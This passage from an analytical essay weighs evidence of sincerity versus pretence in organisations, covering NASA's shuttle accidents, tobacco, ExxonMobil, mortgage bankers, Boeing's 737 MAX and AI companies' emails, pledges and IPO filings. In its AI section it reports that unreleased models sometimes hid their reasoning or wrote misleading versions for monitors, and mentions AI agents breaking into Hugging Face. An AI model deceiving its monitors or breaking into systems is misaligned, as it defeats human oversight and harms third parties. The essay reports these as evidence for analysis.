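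That evening, Thiokol first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon, so a manager who privately thought the Shuttle might well explode would have been risking seven lives and his own career to save a few hours. Mulloy probably saw more at stake, since a permanent limit of 53°F could have kept the Shuttle on the ground for much of the winter. But that gave him at least as much motive to find the engineers' argument weak, through motivated reasoning, as to launch while believing it.

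According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission thought that managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The managers knew that Thiokol's engineers had warned them, and they overrode the warning. But the record does not show that Mulloy or Hardy thought the warning was correct. Both gave technical reasons for rejecting it, and both could point to years of approvals by the same engineers. The claim that they should have known is much easier to defend, because it would have been simple to include the undamaged flights in the analysis.

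It is harder to tell what Lund believed. He told the commission that he could not prove the motor would fail, but this does not mean he believed it would work. The documents from that night cannot establish whether he talked himself into his final recommendation during those thirty minutes or gave it because the customer wanted it.

Vaughan's theory seems strongest for the years from 1981 to 1985, when the engineers and managers mostly agreed and the documents record their reasons. It is weaker for the night before the launch, when they openly disagreed and rank decided the outcome. She argued that the same three causes were at work that night, and that everyone on the call was conforming to NASA's culture. Perhaps they were, but Boisjoly and McDonald conformed only in that they stopped arguing once their superiors had decided. A manager can also use his authority to get the answer he wants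 while sincerely believing that a launch is safe, and he may do it with an easier conscience than a cynic would.

### The second shuttle

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The design specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, just as they had not allowed burned O-rings. Vaughan explained in a chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006) that the agency's engineers had expected some damage to the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the beginning. After foam hit the tiles on the first flight, in 1981, they treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem for the next 22 years. A few days after the accident, the Shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

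The board that investigated the Columbia accident found its organisational causes in the Shuttle programme's history and culture, and said NASA had never fixed those behind the Challenger accident. It also found that engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing during the flight had to show that the damage was dangerous before managers would take it seriously. Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof 17 years earlier.

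Columbia makes it harder to blame Challenger on a few bad managers, since most of the managers had changed by 2003 and the pattern was much the same. It also partly answers Perrow, because managers had no dissent about the foam to suppress for most of the years before the accident. Worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, but nobody wrote a similar series about the foam.

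The board's report, though, is weaker independent support for the theory than it looks, because Vaughan helped to write its conclusions. In *NASA Revisited*, she described testifying to the board, joining its staff and writing a chapter of the report. The board may well have been right to agree with her.

### What the theory needs

Both shuttle cases also ended in disaster. NASA accepted anomalies in many parts on every mission, and nearly all of them did no harm. Some may have involved as much drift as the O-rings, but none has had a book-length study. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in industries from oil to healthcare. They also concede that their own accident cases show how drift happens, not how often it leads to failure. Evidence that an organisation is living with a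 known flaw is therefore not enough to show that it is heading for disaster.

The critic has not necessarily found deviance either. In a 1999 review article, *The Dark Side of Organizations*, Vaughan defined organisational deviance partly as a departure from an organisation's formal goals and from accepted standards. NASA had such standards. The design allowed no damage to the rings, and a working backup had been required since 1977. An investigator can compare erosion of 0.053, 0.090 and 0.171 inches with the limit of zero and see how far the engineers had departed from it. If the designers had expected some erosion from the start, the same measurements might have been routine wear.

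Organisations sometimes relax a rule after learning that it was too strict, so a changed standard is not enough either, and an investigator has to ask what justified the change. Thiokol cut 0.095 inches out of a ring and found that it still sealed, which was real evidence for a looser limit, but only for rings that had sealed to begin with. The safe return of the previous flight was hardly evidence at all. To tell good reasons from bad ones, and sincere reasons from pretexts, an investigator needs documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as the 122,000 pages Vaughan had.

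New technologies may have no settled standard. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the theory to AI companies, point out that industry practice then becomes the baseline. Companies can then all loosen their practices together without any of them appearing to deviate. The best substitute for a settled standard is a limit that a company wrote down for itself before it had a product to launch.

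## How investigators have told sincere belief from pretence in other industries

Even Vaughan's archive doesn't settle what Robert Lund believed when he changed his recommendation on the Challenger launch. Investigators of other industries have had the same trouble and have used four tests. They compare what people said in private with what they said in public, look at what those people did with their own money, look for sacrifices that someone who was only pretending wouldn't have made, and check whether a professed belief changed with the evidence or with the incentives.

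Investigators can expose a liar by examining his private papers, his personal finances and the expensive actions he has taken. But someone who has convinced himself of a convenient belief will usually pass those three tests, so the last test matters especially for AI companies.

### Private papers and public claims

In December 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss growing public fear of lung cancer. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it, the companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. The industry kept calling the question open for more than forty years.

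The companies' own scientists were reaching a different view. R.J. Reynolds scientists wrote in 1956 that cigarette smoke was well established to contain several chemicals from a family known to include carcinogens. By 1962 they were calling the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Philip Morris's research director wrote in 1958 that evidence was building up that heavy smoking contributed to lung cancer. Yet the D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, pointed out that Reynolds was still telling the public that the link was "an open controversy" 28 years after its scientists' 1956 report.

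The date of a statement strongly affects whether it could have been sincere. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the US government's fraud case against the tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the evidence linking smoking to disease grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. An executive who called the question open in January 1954 could therefore have meant it, while one who said the same in 1984 is much harder to believe. The companies argued in court that their pledge in the advertisement was not false at the time. Kessler did not excuse the early statements, because she found that the companies' internal documents already recognised a link in the 1950s.

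Judge Kessler had nearly 14,000 exhibits, but few of them showed anyone plainly lying. One of the clearest cases was Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris. In a 1971 television interview he denied that cigarettes were a hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. For most other statements, Kessler inferred what executives knew from the jobs they held and the research their companies had done. She thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior people had no idea their public statements were false. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning because direct proof of a person's state of mind is rare.

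William Farone, a scientist who joined Philip Morris in 1976, testified that he never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking didn't cause disease. He also said that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence, not whether it was valid. His testimony is strong evidence about the years he worked there, but not about what anyone thought in 1954. Other evidence is more ambiguous than it first appears. William Kloepfer, head of public relations at the industry's trade body, warned its president that they might face a charge, or even a finding, of making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". He may have been admitting that the statements were false, or just describing a legal risk.

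The evidence about "light" cigarettes may be the most damaging, because the companies knew more about them than outside scientists did. In the general argument about cancer, an executive could point to outside doctors who still had doubts. Smokers who switch to a light brand tend to inhale more smoke to get the same nicotine. A researcher at British American Tobacco acknowledged in 1978 that most habitual smokers did this, and Farone testified that his supervisors tried to keep Philip Morris from admitting it publicly.

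Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared numbers instead of words, which reduced the risk of picking only the worst quotations. They reviewed 32 internal documents from the oil company, written between 1977 and 2002, and 72 papers that its scientists had published. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 projections of future temperatures, which the researchers checked against the warming that had occurred by 2019. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) matched the observed warming within statistical uncertainty, and other reasonable ways of counting put the share as high as 83 per cent. Four of the six that failed had predicted too little warming. On average, ExxonMobil's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while 18 projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C.

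In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

The accuracy of the projections has less to do with honesty than headlines about this research suggested. Nobody in 1982 could know that the projections would come true, and a manager who believed a wrong projection while denying it in public would have been just as dishonest. The scientists' view of the uncertainty is more relevant. Their projections implied an uncertainty of about 21 per cent, not much more than the 16 per cent of independent researchers, and they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. Raymond's claim that reasonable predictions were impossible contradicted scientists his company had paid to make such predictions.

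He may still have believed it. The head of an oil company has a motive to look for flaws in a climate model, and motivated reasoning would have helped him find some. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. That reads like a plan to mislead, but someone who sincerely thought others were understating the uncertainty might also have written it.

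ExxonMobil denies that it deceived the public. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors, but that case was about how the company had accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, not its statements about climate science. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

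### Private money

Employees' home purchases can be better evidence of their beliefs than what they write at work, because they are less likely to buy a house to please their boss. After the 2008 financial crisis, many Americans suspected that the bankers who turned home loans into securities had known house prices would collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at what these bankers had done with their own homes.

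"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the homes that 400 mid-level managers had owned since 2000, picking the managers from the attendance list of a mortgage-securities conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. It did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. If the mortgage managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold more homes than the others between 2004 and 2006, or at least bought fewer.

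In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, the mortgage managers sold 2.4 homes without replacing them, the analysts 4.4 and the lawyers 6.0. The managers also made 12.1 purchases of second homes or more expensive ones, against 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, only the gap in purchases between managers and analysts was clearly too large to be chance. But all these differences are the opposite of what we would expect if the managers knew. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' return from trading homes, relative to keeping the ones they started with, was also 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'.

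Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of Cheng and colleagues' research "somewhat flimsy". People betting against the housing market, including the founder of the hedge fund Magnetar, also bought big houses. Pessimists still need somewhere to live, and rich ones may want an impressive home. Cheng and colleagues partly answered this by concentrating on second homes and upgrades, which people can more easily put off. They also found that the managers were quick to sell homes in 2007–2009 that they had bought in 2004–2006, which people tend not to do with houses they bought to enjoy.

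Income growth is a more serious problem for the comparison. Among those who bought homes, the managers' average income rose by 37 per cent between the early 2000s and the boom, while the analysts' rose by only 16 per cent, so the managers had more extra money to spend. But someone who expected a crash should have realised that the bonuses would not last and bought cautiously. The managers' purchases averaged 3.4 times their income during the boom, slightly more than the 3.2 times they had averaged in the years before.

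The researchers couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have offset the risk by betting against housing stocks. The test also covers only what managers believed about house prices in general. A manager could expect prices to keep rising and still know that the loans he was packaging were terrible. Lawsuits have turned up emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. The purchases are good evidence that most of these managers did not foresee a general collapse, but they aren't evidence that anyone was honest about what was in the securities.

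This test would be harder to apply to an AI executive's shares. A mortgage manager who bought a second home lost money if he was wrong about house prices, but shares in an AI company can do very well even if early release is dangerous, at least until something goes badly wrong.

### Acts too expensive for a pretender

Buying a house is an example of a costly signal, an act expensive enough that someone who only pretended to hold a belief would be unlikely to do it. How expensive it has to be depends on what a pretender could gain. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to a company. Delaying a product at a cost of $30 million is weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company would also pay that much for the reputation. A delay that costs $300 million is much better evidence, because a cynical company would lose money on it, while a company that really expected the delay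 to prevent a $500 million accident would come out ahead.

In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the tobacco companies in Kessler's case, publicly admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also put disclosures on its packets, restricted its advertising and helped government lawyers build their cases against its competitors. Kessler concluded that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy, and imposed no remedies on it.

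Liggett's admission that smoking causes cancer was certainly damaging to the company, since it contradicted decades of the industry's legal defence and infuriated the other tobacco companies. But Liggett made it as part of a settlement with state governments, whose lawsuits a small company could hardly afford to lose. So we have to weigh what a company gained from an act as well as what it gave up. Liggett's executives probably did believe the admission, as almost everyone outside the industry did by then, but the deal might have been worth making even if they hadn't.

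A person's willingness to sacrifice or risk something for a claim is evidence that they believe it, not that it is true. In 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, an eminent German hygienist, drank a broth of cholera bacteria to show that the bacteria alone did not cause the disease. He became only mildly ill and took this as support for his theory, which was wrong.

If a company says early release is safer, a better sign that it believes this would be an action that the belief requires but a purely commercial company would rather avoid, such as publishing an embarrassing fault that users had found. The release itself can't be the sign, because a purely commercial company would also release early.

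### How much a match between private and public words proves

Suppose an investigator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, then finds that its internal papers match its public claims. She might put the probability of such a match at 0.9 if the company is sincere, since even honest people occasionally write odd things, and at 0.3 if it is cynical, since some cynics are careful. Bayes' rule multiplies the even odds by 0.9 / 0.3, making them 3 to 1 in favour of sincerity.

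That is useful but far from conclusive. She would have learned more from a mismatch, which has a probability of 0.1 if the company is sincere and 0.7 if it is cynical, and so would have moved the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of cynicism.

Comparing private papers with public statements doesn't help an investigator tell whether a sincere belief is well-founded or the product of motivated reasoning. In both cases people believe what they say in public, so they write the same thing in private. If the probability of a match is 0.9 either way, reading more papers doesn't change the odds between the two. Private money and costly signals have the same limitation, since a person who has fooled himself will bet on his belief as readily as anyone else.

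To make progress, she has to see what happens when the evidence turns against the company's claim but the claim is still profitable. Say that people with a well-founded belief would keep making the claim with a probability of only 0.2, people with a motivated one with a probability of 0.8, and cynics with a probability of 0.9. If the company carries on as before, her estimates change like this:

| What she knows | Well-founded | Motivated | Cynical |
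|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Papers match public claims | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Evidence turns, and the claim stays the same | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

If the company had withdrawn the claim, the chance of a well-founded belief would have risen to 75 per cent. The figures are invented, and none of the columns fits an executive who is indifferent to truth. Her papers would probably be about how journalists receive the claim. But the example explains why a company's critics and defenders can read the same friendly emails and still disagree, since the critics may suspect self-deception and the emails are not evidence for or against it.

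### Whether the belief follows the evidence or the incentives

The ideal test would change the evidence and leave the incentives alone, or the other way round. History occasionally comes close.

At ExxonMobil, the evidence changed while the incentives stayed much the same. Between 1979 and 1985 its scientists repeatedly estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable above natural variation. Supran and colleagues found 11 such estimates, with a median of the year 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, within that range, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, announced that scientists had detected it. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to judge the human role in recent climate change. If the company's doubts had come from the evidence, it should have had fewer of them by then.

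The stubbornness is good evidence that the company's position was not well-founded, but it fits a motivated believer about as well as a liar.

The tobacco companies' statements on nicotine are closer to a case where the incentives changed and the evidence did not. The Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, and the companies continued to deny it. In 1998 the largest of them settled with 46 states. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) reports that two years later Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive. The science had not changed much in those two years, but the legal and political consequences of denial had. Farone testified that executives, scientists and marketing staff at Philip Morris widely accepted, during his time there, that nicotine was the main cause of addiction to smoking.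 If he was right, the company was admitting what its staff had already believed, which suggests that its earlier denials came from cynicism rather than motivated reasoning.

To find motivated reasoning, an investigator needs signs that people were sincere and that their beliefs leaned towards their interests. Both appear among the 400 mortgage managers, of whom 161 worked for firms that sold mortgage securities and 239 for firms that bought them. The sellers' trading in their own homes did about 6 percentage points worse than the buyers', when it should have done better if the sellers had secretly known that the market was unsound. They were apparently sincere, because they lost their own money, and they were more optimistic than people in the same business who had less to gain from optimism. The motorcycle lawsuit experiments produced a similar pattern by assigning people to sides.

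Nobody assigned the mortgage managers their roles, though, so optimists may have chosen to become sellers, just as people who think AI is safe may choose to work for AI companies. Cheng and colleagues cautioned that they could not determine from their tests why the managers were unaware of the bubble. Even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed it.

### One message from a Boeing pilot

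The tobacco and oil cases rest on many documents written over many years. Investigators often have much less evidence, and a single candid message can be hard to interpret.

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, an airliner then in development. He dealt with the group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots would need. Forkner had told the FAA that MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, operated only far outside normal flying conditions. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speeds and was "running rampant", so he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them about the change.

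The FAA left MCAS out of its report on training for the 737 MAX, and airline pilots learned nothing about it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after MCAS reacted to faulty sensor readings. The crashes killed 346 people.

Read literally, the message is evidence that Forkner had been sincere when he spoke to the FAA, because nobody can lie unknowingly if lying means saying what one does not believe. Many people nevertheless took it as a confession when it became public in 2019. Prosecutors concentrated instead on what he did after sending the message, arguing that he now knew he had misinformed the regulator and kept quiet about it. In January 2017 he even reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the training report, saying that it operated way outside normal conditions.

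His lawyers replied that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator, and that Boeing's engineers had never told him how far they had extended the system. If that is true, he may not have known that anything needed correcting. He may also have suspected something and preferred not to ask.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner, the man at the centre of the case, on all four counts of wire fraud. Neither outcome settles whether he was honest. The jurors needed only a reasonable doubt to acquit him, and Boeing's admission spared the company a trial and put the blame on two employees well below the top.

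### Where the tests fail

Forkner's message was at least private and unguarded, but many companies' files are neither, especially since executives learned from the tobacco lawsuits that outsiders might one day read them. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The companies have since had to publish many of the papers they produced in court, but they can withhold others on grounds such as legal privilege. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study of how the companies dealt with a committee of medical experts, notes that they withheld drafts of their presentations to that committee, where one would expect to find statements that were later removed.

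If lawyers vet everything a company writes, a match between its private and public words is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a sincere company's papers match its claims with a probability of 0.9, and a careful cynic's do so with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3. A match then moves even odds only to 9 to 8, or about 53 per cent in favour of sincerity. A thousand matching memos are not much stronger evidence than one if the same legal department approved them all.

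Some people avoid putting anything awkward in writing. When the cigarette companies were planning their response in 1953, someone at their public relations firm noted that no company would claim its brand was less likely "to cause you-know-what", which presumably meant cancer. If they had discussed this only by telephone, there would be no note to interpret. Missing records are weak evidence of guilt, since busy people also fail to write things down, but they are not evidence of innocence.

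Deliberate ignorance is harder still to detect. An executive who suspects that a product is dangerous may decide not to test it, to avoid learning anything she would have to hide. Her emails will match her public statements, and she may even buy the company's shares. She can say truthfully that she has seen no evidence of harm. Most methods for catching liars rely on finding concealed knowledge, which she has deliberately avoided acquiring.

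Comparing a company's public statements with its internal research unfairly favours companies that don't do the research. Investigators could compare ExxonMobil's statements with its climate projections only because it had employed good scientists and let them work on the problem. An oil company that had never studied the climate would have left nothing to compare. In 1984 Philip Morris closed a laboratory in which rats had learned to press a lever for nicotine, which prevented further findings there but could not undo the existing ones.

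Investigators can look for safety tests that a company did not run. Suppose a test is cheap and obvious, and the probability of running it is 0.9 for a company that wanted to know the answer and 0.2 for one that preferred not to know. If the company did not run it, the odds that it preferred not to know rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The inference is much weaker if the test is expensive, or if it seems obvious only after an accident. It is strongest when an employee proposed the test and a manager refused, because then somebody had to decide not to find out. Courts have their own rules for such cases, known as wilful blindness.

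Even complete and honest records can mislead if people at different levels of a company believed different things. A scientist's memo that contradicts a chief executive's speech doesn't prove that the company lied, because the chief executive may never have seen the memo and may have believed the speech. At Boeing, the engineers who extended MCAS knew how it worked, but the pilot who described it to the FAA may not have.

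In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Philip Morris's parent company, Altria Group, asked the Supreme Court whether a company can intend to defraud people when there is no evidence that any particular individual in it did. The court declined to hear the case. The D.C. Circuit had already agreed that a company's intent depends on the intent of specific employees, and had looked at the people who made, ordered or approved each statement. It upheld the verdict because it thought the evidence was enough to infer that senior executives knew the statements were false.

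Structural secrecy of the kind Vaughan found at NASA makes that inference risky in a large organisation. The best evidence is therefore a record that someone sent the information to the person in question. In 1977 a lawyer at Philip Morris sent Cullman a "warning" that a research project partly funded by the industry had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema, so Cullman could not say after that date that nobody had told him.

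## What AI companies' private words and costly choices show about sincerity

Outsiders know much less about AI companies than investigators eventually learned about tobacco companies. A lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's early emails and diaries public, employees have talked to reporters, and a few companies have publicly made expensive choices. Nearly all of this evidence is about whether the companies' leaders think AI is dangerous and whether they would give up money to make it safer, with very little about whether they think *early release* is safer. An executive could be frightened of AI and still use the argument for early release as a pretext.

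### OpenAI's early emails and diaries

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial in California, an advisory jury decided on May 18, 2026, that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press (2026). The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict is not evidence about anyone's honesty and the documents have to be judged without it.

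The private message most relevant to release policy is an email from January 2016, which OpenAI published in 2024 in a reply to Elon Musk. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because publishing everything might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." A month earlier, OpenAI had told the public that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, without mentioning that this might be temporary or that it would help with hiring.

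In the email, Sutskever worried about dangerous AI privately, with no audience to impress, which is fairly good evidence that he meant it. But the email also shows that the founders had a self-interested reason for their policy that they left out of the public version. This is only a weak reason to be careful with OpenAI's later explanations of its release policy, because the email is ten years old and was about scientific papers, not products.

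Musk's lawyers relied more on Brockman's diary. In November 2017 Brockman was considering whether to tell Musk that OpenAI was committed to staying a nonprofit. If they said so and formed a company three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". He also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes longer extracts and argues that they meant the opposite. According to OpenAI, Musk had demanded the commitment as a condition of staying involved, and the founders refused because accepting and then changing course would have been deceptive.

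The longer extracts partly support this. In the same entry Brockman called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, which a cynic would be unlikely to write in a diary. But he also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI chose which passages to publish. At the least, someone who worries in private about whether a statement would be a lie is not indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense. However, the entry is about how to organise and fund a laboratory that had no product to release, so we can't infer from it whether Brockman believes what he says about safety nine years later.

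According to notes of a call that September, Sutskever proposed describing the mission as minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI, and Musk said it was vital to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The founders were evidently discussing extinction in private as well as in public, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because Sutskever was suggesting wording for a mission statement that the public would read. Musk's remark could have been an attempt to manage public perception, but people with sincere principles also care about being seen to keep them.

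Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in 2023. Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati and Sutskever have since founded competing companies, so they are not neutral, but they testified under oath and had worked with him for years. Their testimony is a reason to give Altman's unsupported word less weight. However, it concerns how he treated colleagues, and neither is reported to have said that Altman privately disbelieved the safety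 argument for release.

### What employees say about unreleased models

More recent private views appear in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer thought the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers had no technical way to control these models, which sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

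Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had already delayed training to allow more security work.

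Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) described the sources as more than two dozen employees. Mills had made a weaker claim, attributing part of the account to people outside the companies. Even two dozen would be a tiny share of the companies' thousands of employees, and people with fears are more likely to call a reporter than people without them. So the report is good evidence that some people who know the models have this fear, but poor evidence of how common it is.

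Altman and Amodei had both been saying in public that AI was progressing too fast to keep safe, so the private and public accounts of the danger roughly match, which favours sincerity. If executives had instead been assuring the public that these models were ready, the report would look like the tobacco companies' files. The employees disagree with their leaders mainly about what those leaders will do next, and a prediction that someone will put profit first is not a report of what he believes. The complaint that executives are out of touch counts against cynicism and fits motivated reasoning or structural secrecy better, because a person who hasn't grasped a danger isn't concealing it.

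The report is more awkward for the argument about early release. Mills found that people at both companies were debating whether to keep their best models for internal use instead of releasing them. Employees who favour this do not think releasing these models would make anyone safer, whatever they think about earlier ones. If executives kept making the general argument without mentioning the debate, the mismatch would be worth investigating. So far, the companies have mostly narrowed the argument in public too.

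### Shares, pledges and stock-market plans

Anthropic's founders became much richer on November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading. Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion, and his sister Daniela's rose to $22.8 billion, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Daniela is the company's president. All seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. The company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and has promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

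The founders' pledge is voluntary, so it will be much better evidence once they carry it out. Even then, they would still have a large financial interest. If Dario Amodei's whole fortune were in Anthropic shares, he would keep about $4.5 billion after giving away 80 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the share price would then add about $450 million to what he kept and $1.8 billion to what he gave. Someone who plans to spend the money on good causes may find it easier to believe that the company should grow, because the growth no longer feels selfish. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely explanation for what he says, but it does little to rule out motivated reasoning.

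OpenAI was also moving towards a stock-market listing in May, when its valuation was $852 billion. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI does business with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. He therefore had some financial interest in OpenAI's success without owning its shares, which is a conflict of interest but doesn't show what he believes.

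The test that Cheng and colleagues applied to the mortgage managers' homes mostly fails for extinction. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If it happened, it would not matter whether he had kept his Anthropic shares or bought government bonds, so we can't infer from his keeping them whether he means the figure. A sale would also be weak evidence of what anyone else believes. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*), but a person with most of her savings in one company has good reason to sell some of her shares whatever she thinks about AI.

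Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before the listing, is more informative. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people in its own organisation shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

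The website The State of AI argued that the warning in Anthropic's S-1 deserved more weight than the company's earlier ones. It said that talking about extinction had carried little risk and helped the brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That is only partly right, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out but rarely have a case over one it included, so lawyers put in everything they can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down. He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and also understated how much Anthropic would pay for safety, apparently to sound as normal as possible.

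If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic sounded less alarmed about AI's dangers in its prospectus than its leaders did in their essays and speeches. A critic could say that the company sounds most alarmed where this won't hurt its business, while a defender could say that it believes the essays and toned down the prospectus to sell shares. Either way, it seems to have changed its emphasis to suit its audience, which is a reason to discount the tone of any single statement, but it did not contradict itself about whether the danger exists.

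### A letter, a cancelled release and an unflattering study

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Scott Alexander went through the signatories' names soon afterwards in the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

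| Company | Chief executive | Others who signed | Company account endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed after publication | Chief scientist; five of seven co-founders | Yes |
| OpenAI | Altman had not signed | Chief scientist | Apparently |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis had not signed | One of three co-founders | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg had not signed | Chief scientist | No |
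| xAI | Musk had not signed | None that Alexander named | No |

The signatories risked little by signing the letter. It asked a government to develop tools and did not commit anyone to slowing down. A thousand colleagues also signed, and management at two of the companies approved. Alexander gave a 30 per cent chance to the theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter, but he thought it valuable because staff now knew that they could support a slowdown openly. The letter is fairly good evidence that the most junior signatories were sincerely concerned, since they gained little publicity from it. It is weak evidence of the companies' sincerity, because a cynical company would happily endorse a request for somebody else to act.

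A willingness to slow down only if everyone else does is similarly hard to interpret. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. A cynic would say that such a promise commits Anthropic to nothing until its rivals agree. But a sincere person would offer the same promise if she thought stopping alone would achieve nothing, and Alexander estimated that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 per cent. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised, without that condition, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe.

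He compared the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour and chooses 90. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to Huamani. Anthropic may still be holding back a great deal even as it accelerates, but outsiders can't measure how much because they can't see how fast it could go.

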